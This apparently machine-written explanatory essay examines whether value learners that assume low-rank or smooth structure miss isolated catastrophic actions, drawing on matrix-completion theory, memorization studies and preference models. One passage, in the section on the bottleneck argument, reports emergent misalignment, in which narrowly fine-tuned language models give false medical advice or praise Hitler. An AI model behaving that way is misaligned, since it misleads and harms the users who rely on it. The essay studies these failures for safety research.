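# Smooth Value Generalization and Isolated Catastrophic Actions

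## The question: filling in values from a few examples

Value learning research tries to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as their choices and ratings. This evidence covers only a small part of what a system might later be able to do. To fill in the rest, the system assumes that human values follow a simple pattern, in which similar situations call for similar actions or a few underlying factors account for most of what people like and dislike. Mathematicians have proved that this method works under certain conditions, but those conditions rule out patterns with one extreme, isolated entry, and some disastrous actions look exactly like such an entry. The question is whether a system that learns values this way must therefore fail to foresee rare catastrophes.

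The wider difficulty is called the value generalization problem, which de Font-Reaulx (2025) illustrates with a scorpion in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Almost everyone wants no scorpion in the bedroom, but few people have shown this by running away from one, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict this preference from their other preferences. The problem grows as systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song needs to know about taste in music, but a far more capable system needs accurate values for outcomes that have never happened, including novel catastrophes. Statistical extrapolation has no precedents to work from in those cases.

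### States, actions and the value table

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn what to do from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the agent's activity into time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number for how good the action was at that moment. A state together with one action available in it is a state-action pair.

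Reward is immediate, and in their *Introduction* Sutton and Barto separate it from value, which concerns the long run. The long-run figure for a state-action pair is its Q-value: the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts well from then on. For a state $s$ and an action $a$,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

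where $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state $s'$, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Actions with the same immediate reward can have very different Q-values. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If both actions give zero immediate reward, and every later step gives a reward of 1 on the good branch and −1 on the bad one, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ their Q-values are 99 and −99.

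A value table has a row for each state, a column for each action, and a reward or a Q-value in each cell. The table below gives rewards for a household robot that finds a small fire.

| What is burning | Pour water on it | Cover it | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tea towel in the sink | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Paper in a metal bin | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| A log that has rolled off the hearth | 12 | 9 | −6 |
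| Oil in a frying pan | −100 | 12 | −8 |

The numbers are invented, but the odd cell reflects a real danger. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, assigns water extinguishers to fires in paper, cloth and wood (*Portable Fire Extinguishers*). For burning oil, the London Fire Brigade warns that water could create a fireball (*What to do if a pan catches fire?*). The Cambridge Fire Department in Massachusetts (2023) reported two kitchen fires in which people threw water into burning pans of grease and spread the flames. Sprinklers contained both fires until crews arrived, and one resident suffered minor burns. Turning off the heat and covering the pan with a lid would have been better.

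### Completing a table from a sample of its cells

Suppose a learner sees some of the cells and has to guess the others. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, compare this task to guessing the missing answers in a half-finished survey, or predicting how Netflix customers would rate films they have not rated. The task is impossible without further assumptions, because an unseen cell could contain any number.

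One common assumption is that the table has low rank. A table's rank $r$ is the smallest number of basic rows that can be combined to produce all the others. A square table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns holds $n^2$ numbers, but if its rank is $r$, $(2n-r)r$ numbers determine it. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank 10, that is 19,900 numbers instead of a million. Ideally, a completion method would find the lowest-rank table that matches every known cell. An exact search takes too long to be practical on large tables, so practical methods minimize a related quantity that is easier to compute.

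We can try this on the fire table by hiding the cell for pouring water on the oil. The rows for the towel, the paper and the log are all multiples of one basic row, (4, 3, −2). The visible entries in the oil row, 12 and −8, are four times the matching entries of the basic row, so the missing one should be 4 × 4 = 16. This gives the table rank 1, while any other number, including the true value, −100, gives it rank 2. The learner therefore gives its highest estimate in the table to the one action that spreads the fire through the kitchen.

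Changing one cell can raise a table's rank by at most one, so a large table can have low rank and still contain an extreme entry. The problem with the fire table is that a simpler table fits the visible cells equally well.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, reason that values should have low rank because the dynamics of a system tie the values of connected states together, and because similar states may share their best actions. They built a toy world with 1,000 states and 100 actions, drew every reward at random, and still found that the optimal Q-table had low rank. In the task of keeping a pendulum upright, with 2,500 states and 1,000 actions, the table had an approximate rank of 7, which means that seven basic patterns captured more than 99 percent of its variation. More than 40 of 57 Atari games also showed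 low rank, though there the team could only examine small batches of states and the values a trained network assigned to them. On the control tasks, an agent could compute about 20 percent of the cells in each round of planning, fill in the rest, and perform almost as well as the optimal policy.

The remaining 1 percent could include a disaster. In a 2,500-by-1,000 table whose ordinary entries are all about 1 in size, the squares of those entries add up to about 2.5 million. A single disastrous entry of −100 adds 10,000, or 0.4 percent, so the table's approximate rank could still be 7 even though that entry is a hundred times larger than any other.

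Smoothness is an assumption about distance: values change slowly as one moves from a situation to its neighbours. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a version that they call local generalization. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and what it learned from the mentor in one situation $x'$ remains nearly as good in a similar situation $x$:

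$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in that situation, $\lVert x-x' \rVert$ is the distance between the two situations, and the constant $L$ limits how fast the payoff can fall with distance. The payoff in this model is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe. If $L$ is 0.01 and two situations are 5 units apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other lowers that probability by at most 0.05. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the distance measures. If the robot describes a fire only by its size and its room, a burning bin and a burning pan can be almost zero distance apart, even though the water the mentor throws on the bin would be disastrous on the pan.

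A learner can also score each action by adding up a few weighted features, such as the size of the fire and how much heat the action removes. All of these learners are smooth generalizers, meaning that they fill in unseen cases by assuming the true pattern is simple.

### Isolated catastrophic actions

A spike is an entry, or a tiny region, whose value is far from what one would predict from its neighbours, row and column. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use the word for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. An isolated catastrophic action is a state-action pair that has a disastrous value and is a spike in the learner's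 representation.

The closing words of that definition matter because an action can be isolated for one learner and not for another. OSHA puts grease in the same class as gasoline, solvents and some paints, and fires in that class call for carbon dioxide or dry chemical extinguishers. If a learner sorted fires by fuel and had seen water go wrong on gasoline, it would have a neighbouring example to learn from, and water on burning oil would no longer be isolated.

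Heaven or Hell is a slightly different problem. The agent there has no relevant information about either action, so it has no grounds for preferring one. With a spike, the agent can use the values of the surrounding cells, but they make the action look good.

Many terrible actions are not isolated. Pouring petrol on a fire is bad whatever is burning, so its whole column is bad, and a few observations in that column should teach most learners to avoid it. They do need some observations there, because, as Candès and Recht point out, no method can complete a table if the sample skips an entire row or column. They also note that when one row is arbitrary and every other row is zero, a learner has to see practically all of the table to recover it. The same holds for columns, so if the harm done by petrol varied without a pattern from fire to fire, the learner could not work out the exact values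 from a few examples, but it would still have reason to avoid using petrol.

Other disasters come after a series of worsening states, and Q-values can fall before the disaster happens. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter by Sutton and Barto, describes updates that transfer value back from each state to the states before it. Suppose that a corridor with no exits ends in a loss of 100, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The last step has a Q-value of −100, the step before it −90, the one before that −81, then about −73. A learner that has seen some of these values can extrapolate to the others. This gradual decline depends on the corridor having no exits. Q-values assume that the agent acts well afterwards, so if an escape stays open until the final step, the earlier steps keep their good Q-values and the final step can still be an isolated spike.

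A rare event can still resemble known ones. *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*, from the Washington State Department of Health, lists ammonia, acids, hydrogen peroxide, some oven cleaners and some insecticides among the things that react with bleach. Someone who had seen three of these mixtures go wrong would have good reason to avoid a fourth, even if people rarely try it. That inference depends on which examples the learner has seen. *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*, from the Georgia Department of Public Health, stresses that common products that are safe alone can be dangerous together. A learner that had only seen them used alone would have no hint of the danger.

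### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for pessimism is short.

1. A system that learns values fits a simple pattern to sparse data.
2. The mathematical guarantees for such fits exclude spikes.
3. Some catastrophes are spikes.
4. Catastrophes seldom or never appear in the data.

Therefore the learner will miss them.

An argument from necessity supports Premise 1. Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, calculates that people could not supply enough demonstrations for a system to learn values with a thousand independent dimensions, so values are learnable only if they are much simpler than that. The argument leaves open whether values are that simple, and whether the systems people train learn them that way. The evidence is covered in the next section and in the section on reward models, the networks that developers train to score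 other models' outputs.

Premise 2 comes from the theory. In *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, Negahban and Wainwright (2010) write that one must exclude "overly 'spiky'" matrices. They measure this with a spikiness ratio, which compares a table's largest entry with its typical one. The sections on matrix completion and smooth functions explain how much this rules out and when a learner can still recover a spike.

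De Font-Reaulx raises a serious objection to premise 3. People confidently predict that a stranger would hate a catastrophe nobody has lived through, because it would wreck other things the stranger cares about, such as health. Values are connected as means and ends, so a learner that knows what causes what can infer new values from old ones. It could give pouring water on burning oil a terrible score without having seen an example, because it knows that water spreads burning oil and that people hate burns. An unprecedented event is therefore not necessarily isolated. How often this inference works depends on how the learner describes situations and actions, which a separate section covers.

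Premise 4 is plausible, but it depends on how the examples are collected. People avoid catastrophes, so records of ordinary behaviour contain few of them, and an agent that gathers its own data by trial and error has to cause a catastrophe to record one. Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If a state-action pair makes up one in a million of the cases a learner could draw, 100,000 random draws miss it about 90 percent of the time. But developers can also search for catastrophes deliberately, in simulation or by asking experts to label invented cases. The sections on safe reinforcement learning and on language-model agents describe how far these efforts have gone.

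The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Under the guarantees in premise 2, the completed table is accurate if the table has no spikes and the sample is large enough. When the table has a spike, the theorem does not apply, but the completion could still be accurate, because the sample may happen to include the spike or the learner may know something about oil that is not in the table.

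Showing that a learner will fail requires a different proof, which is easy in one narrow case. Suppose two tables agree everywhere except in one cell, which holds 16 in one table and −100 in the other. If the learner's only information is data that omit that cell, it receives the same data for both tables and must give the same estimate for the cell. Whatever method the learner uses, that estimate is off by at least 58 for one of the tables.

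A wrong estimate does harm only if the agent meets the burning pan, ranks water first and acts on the ranking. An agent that keeps track of which cells it has never seen could refuse to trust its estimates for them, or ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and local generalization holds, an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

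## Are learned values really simple?

Premise 1 was that a value learner fits a simple pattern to sparse data. This could be false because human values are too complicated for any simple pattern, or because the networks that learn them store the exceptions along with the pattern. There is evidence on both points, but much of the evidence for simple values concerns how people differ from one another, not how values vary across situations.

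### Twenty-one categories

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, studied why people prefer one chatbot answer to another. They used Chatbot Arena, a public dataset in which people compare two models' answers, and kept 18,319 English comparisons that had a single question and a clear winner. They asked the language model GPT-4o why the person might have preferred each winning answer, then merged the 4,469 distinct preferences it listed into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 percent of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48 percent), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent). The team reports that these 21 capture more than 89 percent of the variation in preferences across people.

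They also showed 50 human raters some of the winning answers, with a list of possible reasons for each. The raters chose "other reason(s)" only about 8 percent of the time.

The 89 percent figure is the share of the data that fits under one of the labels, not statistical variance. It also seems to depend on counting common preferences more than once, since the 21 categories contain only 2,752 of the 4,469 distinct preferences, or 62 percent. The 1 percent cutoff is a bigger problem for our question. One percent of 18,319 is 183, so a preference that decided 150 comparisons would have been dropped. The prompt also asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, and none of the 21 categories concerns safety or harm. The study is good evidence that a short list describes what people usually like in a chatbot's answer, but its method removes rare preferences, so it can't show whether those are simple.

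*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a proper measure of variance and takes as its benchmark principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the few directions along which data vary most. In four domains, a small set of dimensions described in plain language explained a large fraction of the variance that the same number of PCA directions would explain.

### Fitting a new person from a few examples

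If people's preferences are mixtures of a few ingredients, a system should be able to learn a new person's mixture quickly. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, built a reward model on this assumption. It scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, for person $i$, as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y)$$

where $R_1,\dots,R_B$ are scoring functions that everyone shares, and the weights $w_{i,b}$ belong to one person, are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that one function rewards detail and gives an answer 8, while another rewards brevity and gives it 2. Someone with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would score the answer 3.5. For a new person, the system keeps the functions fixed and learns only the weights. The team tried values of $B$ from 2 to 50 and chose among them by testing on held-out data.

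*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each person as a mixture of $K$ prototypes. It proves that, with enough people in the training data, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with $K$ rather than with the much larger number of features that describe an answer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also assumes that a few numbers can describe each person's preferences, and it infers a person's rewards from about ten responses.

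The table shows how often the LoRe and PAL models picked the answer that a new person preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model and data | Examples per new person | Accuracy | One model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM (simulated people) | 9 | 93–96% | 86–93% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| LoRe, PRISM conversations | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
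| PAL, Reddit summaries labelled by length | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |

The highest scores come from artificially simple data. The simulated people in PersonalLLM are mixtures of ten existing reward models, so their preferences have a rank of at most ten. In PAL's Reddit data, people differ only in the summary length they prefer. A majority prefers long summaries and a minority short ones, so two prototypes are enough. PRISM is a harder test, with 1,286 real participants split evenly between training and testing. The ten-point gain on PRISM, from about four examples per person, is the best evidence in the table that real people's preferences share a structure.

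Even so, LoRe was wrong on 29 percent of the PRISM comparisons. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, built predictors of people's choices between chatbot conversations and found that accuracy stopped improving at roughly 66 percent, regardless of architecture. Some of the errors may come from noise in people's choices, and some from structure that the predictors miss. Data collection can also make preferences look simpler than they are. Chen and colleagues beat the previous best model on a dataset of image preferences, with 70.5 percent accuracy against 68.0, and report that a single prototype was enough. They suspect that strict instructions to the raters made the answers uniform.

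A more basic reason not to rely on these results is that LoRe's table differs from the fire table. In the fire table, rows are situations and columns are actions. In LoRe's table, rows are people and columns are pairs of a prompt and an answer. Low rank there means that people differ in few ways, and such a table can have low rank while containing a catastrophe. If everyone gives the advice "pour water on the burning oil" a score of −100, every row has the same entry in that column. One shared scoring function could produce all of those entries, but that function could still be extremely complicated.

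In practice LoRe's shared functions are simple. Each is a weighted sum of 4,096 features that an existing, unchanged reward model computes. This makes LoRe a smooth generalizer. The score LoRe predicts for a person is also a weighted average of the shared functions' scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If none of the shared functions gives the advice about water a terrible score, no choice of personal weights will produce one, however strongly the new person objects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in PAL, which fails to generalize to people outside the range of its prototypes.

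### The bottleneck argument

Zarncke's case for low-dimensional values relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations, $m$, from which a system can learn to perform about as well as an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in performance, $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure and $\gamma$ the discount rate. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations, and ten features about 120 million. Zarncke concludes that values are learnable only if they first pass through a bottleneck that reduces them to a few dimensions, and suggests that the brain contains such a bottleneck. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a side effect of compression.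 Zarncke also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

The formula can't support this conclusion. It gives a sufficient number of demonstrations but doesn't show that fewer would fail. It also takes the features as given, although having the right features is the hard part. If a robot already had a feature for "this will spread burning oil", it could easily learn the danger of water by learning a single weight.

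In a discussion of the argument on the forum LessWrong, one commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are simple. In experiments on this effect, a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, also behaves badly elsewhere, for instance by giving false medical advice or supporting Hitler. One or a few directions in the network's internal activity often control the change. The commenter inferred that the model's whole understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

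Another commenter replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network contains what the model knows about elephants. Similarly, a "goodness" direction shows where the model places an action on a scale from good to bad, but not how complicated the rule for placing it is.

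The first commenter accepted much of this and made the weaker claim that the concept of goodness in some of these models can't be enormous. These models have only about 8 billion parameters, which fit in 8 gigabytes and also hold everything else the models have learned. That is true, but one percent of 8 gigabytes is 80 megabytes, enough for 800,000 exceptions at 100 bytes each.

The reply about elephants seems right, and it matters for premise 1. A one-dimensional score can still have a spike in it. Whether a learner gets the spike right depends on how the network computes the score, and that depends on what training does to a network.

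### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training data. This method learns common patterns faster than rare ones. Take a linear model with two unrelated features, one present in half of the examples and the other in one of every 10,000. With a step size of 1, each step removes half of the remaining error in the common feature's weight, but only one ten-thousandth of the error in the rare feature's weight. After ten steps the common feature's weight is 99.9 percent of the way to its correct value, while the rare feature's weight needs almost 7,000 steps to get halfway.

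Given enough training, though, large networks can fit almost anything. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard methods reach more than 90 percent accuracy on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when the labels are completely random. No simple pattern links the images to random labels, so the networks must be memorizing the labels.

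Feldman gives a theory of why memorization can be useful. He treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. When many subpopulations are rare but together make up a substantial share of the data (a long-tailed distribution), a training set of $n$ examples will contain only one example from many of them. The learner may be unable to label members of such a subpopulation correctly until it has seen one. It also can't tell from one example whether the subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, which makes it worth learning, or is so rare that it will hardly ever come up again. To avoid missing useful examples, it has to memorize useless ones too, including some that are mislabelled.

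Feldman defines the memorization of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained model. If a network labels a picture correctly 95 percent of the time after training on it and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85. He also calculates what it costs not to memorize. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

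Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70 percent samples of the data and comparing networks trained with and without a given image. On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. They also found 1,462 test images that depended noticeably on particular memorized training images, including 1,298 that depended on just one.

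On CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, they removed the training images that had such an effect. Accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72 to 45 percent, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Some of the strongest effects came from near-duplicate photographs, which are easier to recognize than a new danger. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those involved images that looked alike but came from different sets of photographs.

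*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network trained to suppress memorization on a long-tailed version of ImageNet did not learn the classes with fewer than 80 training images. Performance on the larger classes sometimes improved. All of this evidence comes from photographs, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorization extends to more typical datasets. Still, the experiments rule out a strong version of premise 1, in which a network learns only the simple pattern.

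### Seen and unseen spikes

A network can store an exception only if the exception is in its training data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for a linear model whose weights all start at zero. Without noise, the model recovers the exact weight of most rare features in the training data, including many that appear only once. The weight of a feature that never appears stays at exactly zero, because no example changes it.

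In the fire table, the visible cells suggested a value of 16 for pouring water on burning oil, but the true value was −100. Suppose a linear model has one feature that is present only when water meets burning oil, and its other features together also predict 16. Without a training example of such a fire, that feature's weight stays at 0 and the prediction stays at 16. If the training data include one such example, and the other examples fix the other weights, the feature's weight becomes −116 and the prediction becomes −100.

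One example can also protect against similar cases, not just exact repeats. Feldman's theory assumes that what a model learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others, so a robot could learn about many burning pans from one.

Zhou and colleagues show that stored exceptions can combine. They trained networks to add up the labels of three images, and included ten unfamiliar characters that appeared once each. They then tested the networks on pairs of these characters that had never appeared together. Networks that processed each image separately and memorized the training data had test losses (a measure of error) of 0.14 to 0.18. A network that processed the three images together had a loss of about 23, even though it had also memorized the data. So combining exceptions depends on the architecture, and here it worked because the labels add up. Water on burning oil is dangerous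 because the effects of the two don't add up in this way, so a robot that knows how water behaves on burning paper and how a lid behaves on burning oil can't predict the fireball by adding the two together.

Storage can fail too. If a column of positive numbers contains a single −100, the learner has no statistical way to tell from that record alone whether it is real or a typing error. Developers often use weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and makes it less likely to fit unusual records. When Zhou and colleagues applied strong weight decay to the simplest of their networks, its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but its loss on the pairs of rare characters rose from 0.18 to 2.87. A developer watching the training loss would have had little reason to worry. Networks can also forget catastrophes they have learned to avoid, which the section on safe reinforcement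 learning covers.

Which part of the network a developer trains may matter. In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on samples of the data. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image, which suggests that most memorization happens in the earlier layers, but doesn't show that a last layer can't store something new. Still, LoRe also trains only a final layer on frozen features, and it would be unwise to assume that such a model can learn an exception the features don't already represent.

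### Why explained variance cannot reveal a missing spike

Suppose two models predict the 2,500-by-1,000 table from the previous section, where a single entry of −100 made up only 0.4 percent of the sum of squares. The share of variance that a model explains is 1 minus the ratio of its total squared error to that sum.

Model A predicts every ordinary cell exactly but predicts 0 for the disaster, so it explains 99.6 percent of the variance. Model B is off by 0.2 on every ordinary cell but predicts the disaster exactly. Its total squared error is about 100,000, so it explains 96 percent of the variance. A developer who chose by explained variance would pick model A, although only model B would avoid the disaster.

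If a model explains 89 percent of the variance in a table of this size, the unexplained part could all come from one missed entry more than 550 times the typical size. If the model explains 99.9 percent, the missed entry could still be about 50 times the typical size.

These figures apply only if the developer can check every cell. A small random test sample would probably miss the disaster, and model A would then get a perfect score. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which existing evaluation practices obscure rare but consequential failures.

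The accuracy figures for LoRe and PAL are even less sensitive to a spike. They measure how often the model ranks two answers correctly, so preferring a fatal answer to a safe one lowers accuracy by the same amount as preferring a slightly wordy answer to a concise one.

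## Why one extreme entry defeats matrix completion

Premise 2 was that the mathematical guarantees for completing a table exclude spikes. They do, but in different ways. Some rule out any isolated entry, however small, while others allow one but require more samples as it grows.

### Completing a table with the nuclear norm

Completion methods rely on the singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns:

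$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k$ holds one number per row of $M$, and each $v_k$ holds one number per column. Multiplying each entry of $u_k$ by each entry of $v_k$ gives a rank-1 matrix, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is that matrix's weight in $M$. The rank of $M$ is the number of nonzero singular values.

Since searching for the lowest rank takes too long, Candès and Recht minimize the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm:

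$$\text{minimize } \|X\|_* = \sum_k \sigma_k(X) \quad \text{subject to } X_{ij} = M_{ij} \text{ for every known cell}$$

The nuclear norm is convex, so a computer can find its minimum efficiently.

In the fire table, let $x$ be the hidden value of pouring water on burning oil. With the other cells fixed, the nuclear norm is approximately

$$\sqrt{x^2 + 27\,|x-16| + 614}$$

This equals 117 when $x$ is −100 and 29.5 when $x$ is 16. It reaches its minimum of 29.4 when $x$ is about 13.5. The nuclear norm favours small entries as well as few patterns, so the estimate is a little below 16, the value that gives the lowest rank, but it is still the highest number in the table.

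In large tables the two criteria often agree exactly. Candès and Recht proved that for most $n \times n$ tables of rank $r$, a random sample of about $n^{1.2}\, r \log n$ cells is enough to recover all the others without error, provided the rank is not too large. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) brought the number close to the minimum that any method needs. The version in *Mathematics of Data Science*, a textbook by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), requires

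$$m \ge C\,\mu\, n\, r \log^2 n$$

random samples, where $n$ is the larger dimension of the table, $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and $\mu$ measures how far the table's structure is concentrated in a few rows or columns. Recovery then succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/n^3$.

A table with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions can be built by assigning 1 or −1 to each row and column and making each entry the product of its row's and column's values. Every entry is then 1 or −1, and the table has rank 1, with 1,000 as its only nonzero singular value. For this table $\mu$ is 1, so with $C = 1$ the formula requires about 48,000 samples.

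Suppose the learner makes 50,000 uniform random draws. Each draw reveals whether one row's sign matches one column's. Each row gets about 50 draws, which is plenty to work out the pattern.

Next, change one cell from 1 to −100. The chance that 50,000 draws include it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{50{,}000} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, the original pattern fits everything that the learner has seen. The pattern has a nuclear norm of 1,000, while the true table has a nuclear norm of about 1,101. The method therefore rejects the true table and fills the disastrous cell with a 1.

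### Incoherence rules out isolated entries of any size

Candès and Recht illustrate the problem with a table that has a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 1, the lowest a non-zero table can have, but a learner that sees a random 90 percent of the cells will see only zeros one time in ten. Bandeira and colleagues point out that in the worst case one would have to look at every cell. A larger region can cause the same problem, as in Candès and Recht's example of a table that is zero outside a two-by-two corner.

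To exclude such tables, they require incoherence, which means that the structure has to be spread over many rows and columns. Let $U$ be the space of all mixtures of the column patterns $u_1, \dots, u_r$, and let $e_i$ be the column with a 1 in row $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The coherence of $U$ is

$$\mu(U) = \frac{n}{r}\,\max_{i}\,\|P_U e_i\|^2$$

where $P_U e_i$ is the part of $e_i$ that lies in $U$. The quantity $\|P_U e_i\|^2$ is row $i$'s share of the structure. The shares of all the rows add up to $r$, so the average share is $r/n$, and coherence compares the largest share with the average. It ranges from 1, when all the shares are equal, to $n/r$, when one row has a share of 1. The same definition applies to columns.

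In the original plus-and-minus table, every row has a share of 1/1,000 and the coherence is 1. The −100 adds a second pattern confined to one row and one column. That row's share rises to 1, and with a rank of 2 the coherence is 1,000/2 = 500, the highest possible value. With $\mu$ at 500 or more and $C = 1$, the sampling formula requires at least 48 million samples, but the table has only one million cells, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

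The coherence does not depend on the size of the change. If the cell held 1.01 instead of −100, the table would still have rank 2, one row would still have a share of 1 and the coherence would still be 500. The incoherence condition therefore excludes tables with a harmless irregularity as well as tables that contain a disaster. That makes sense if the goal is to recover every cell exactly, since exact recovery does not allow even an error of 0.01.

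Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, compared three standard methods on artificial tables. They say that methods that work from a fixed sample typically break down at high coherence. Methods that choose which cells to look at next, for example by estimating each row's share (its leverage score), can do better. The next section covers them.

### The spikiness ratio takes size into account

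Negahban and Wainwright wanted a condition that would tolerate small irregularities. Their spikiness ratio divides a table's largest entry, ignoring signs, by its root-mean-square entry:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{sp}}(M) = \frac{\max_{i,j}|M_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

For a table with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns, the ratio is 1 if all entries have the same size and $\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$ if only one entry is non-zero. In a 1,000-by-1,000 table, the ratio therefore ranges from 1 to 1,000.

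The original table has a spikiness ratio of 1. With the −100, the squares of the entries add up to 1,009,999, the root-mean-square entry is about 1.005, and the ratio is 99.5. If the altered cell held 1.01 instead, the ratio would be 1.01. Negahban and Wainwright give a similar example, in which a small addition to one cell violates incoherence but hardly affects spikiness, and their method still recovers the table approximately.

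Their counterexample, which they credit to Candès and Plan, is again the table with a single 1. A sample much smaller than the table almost certainly contains only zeros. A learner that guesses zero everywhere then fits the sample perfectly but misses the 1, the only entry that distinguishes this table from one with all zeros.

Their Theorem 1 says when this can't happen. Let $\Delta$ be the error table, that is, the learner's estimate minus the truth. For $m$ uniform draws, the theorem can be written as

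$$\text{RMS}_{\text{sampled}}(\Delta) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{8}\,\text{RMS}_{\text{all}}(\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{128\,\alpha_{\mathrm{sp}}(\Delta)}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where RMS is the root-mean-square error, first over the sampled cells and then over the whole table. With high probability the inequality holds for all error tables at once, as long as they are neither too spiky nor too far from low rank. The learner can only check its errors on the sampled cells. The theorem assures it that a large overall error would show up there.

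With 50,000 draws, the bracket equals 0.43 if the errors all have the same size and their table is close enough to low rank. The error on the sample must then be at least a nineteenth of the overall error. If only one cell has an error, $\alpha_{\mathrm{sp}}(\Delta)$ is 1,000 and the bracket is −571. The theorem then gives only a negative lower bound on the sample error, which any error satisfies. Making the bracket positive would require more than 16 billion draws.

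The theorem restricts only the error table, not the true table. If the true table has a −100 and the estimate has −100 in the same cell, the error there is zero. The error table can also be spiky even if the true table is flat, because the learner's estimate may contain one extreme value.

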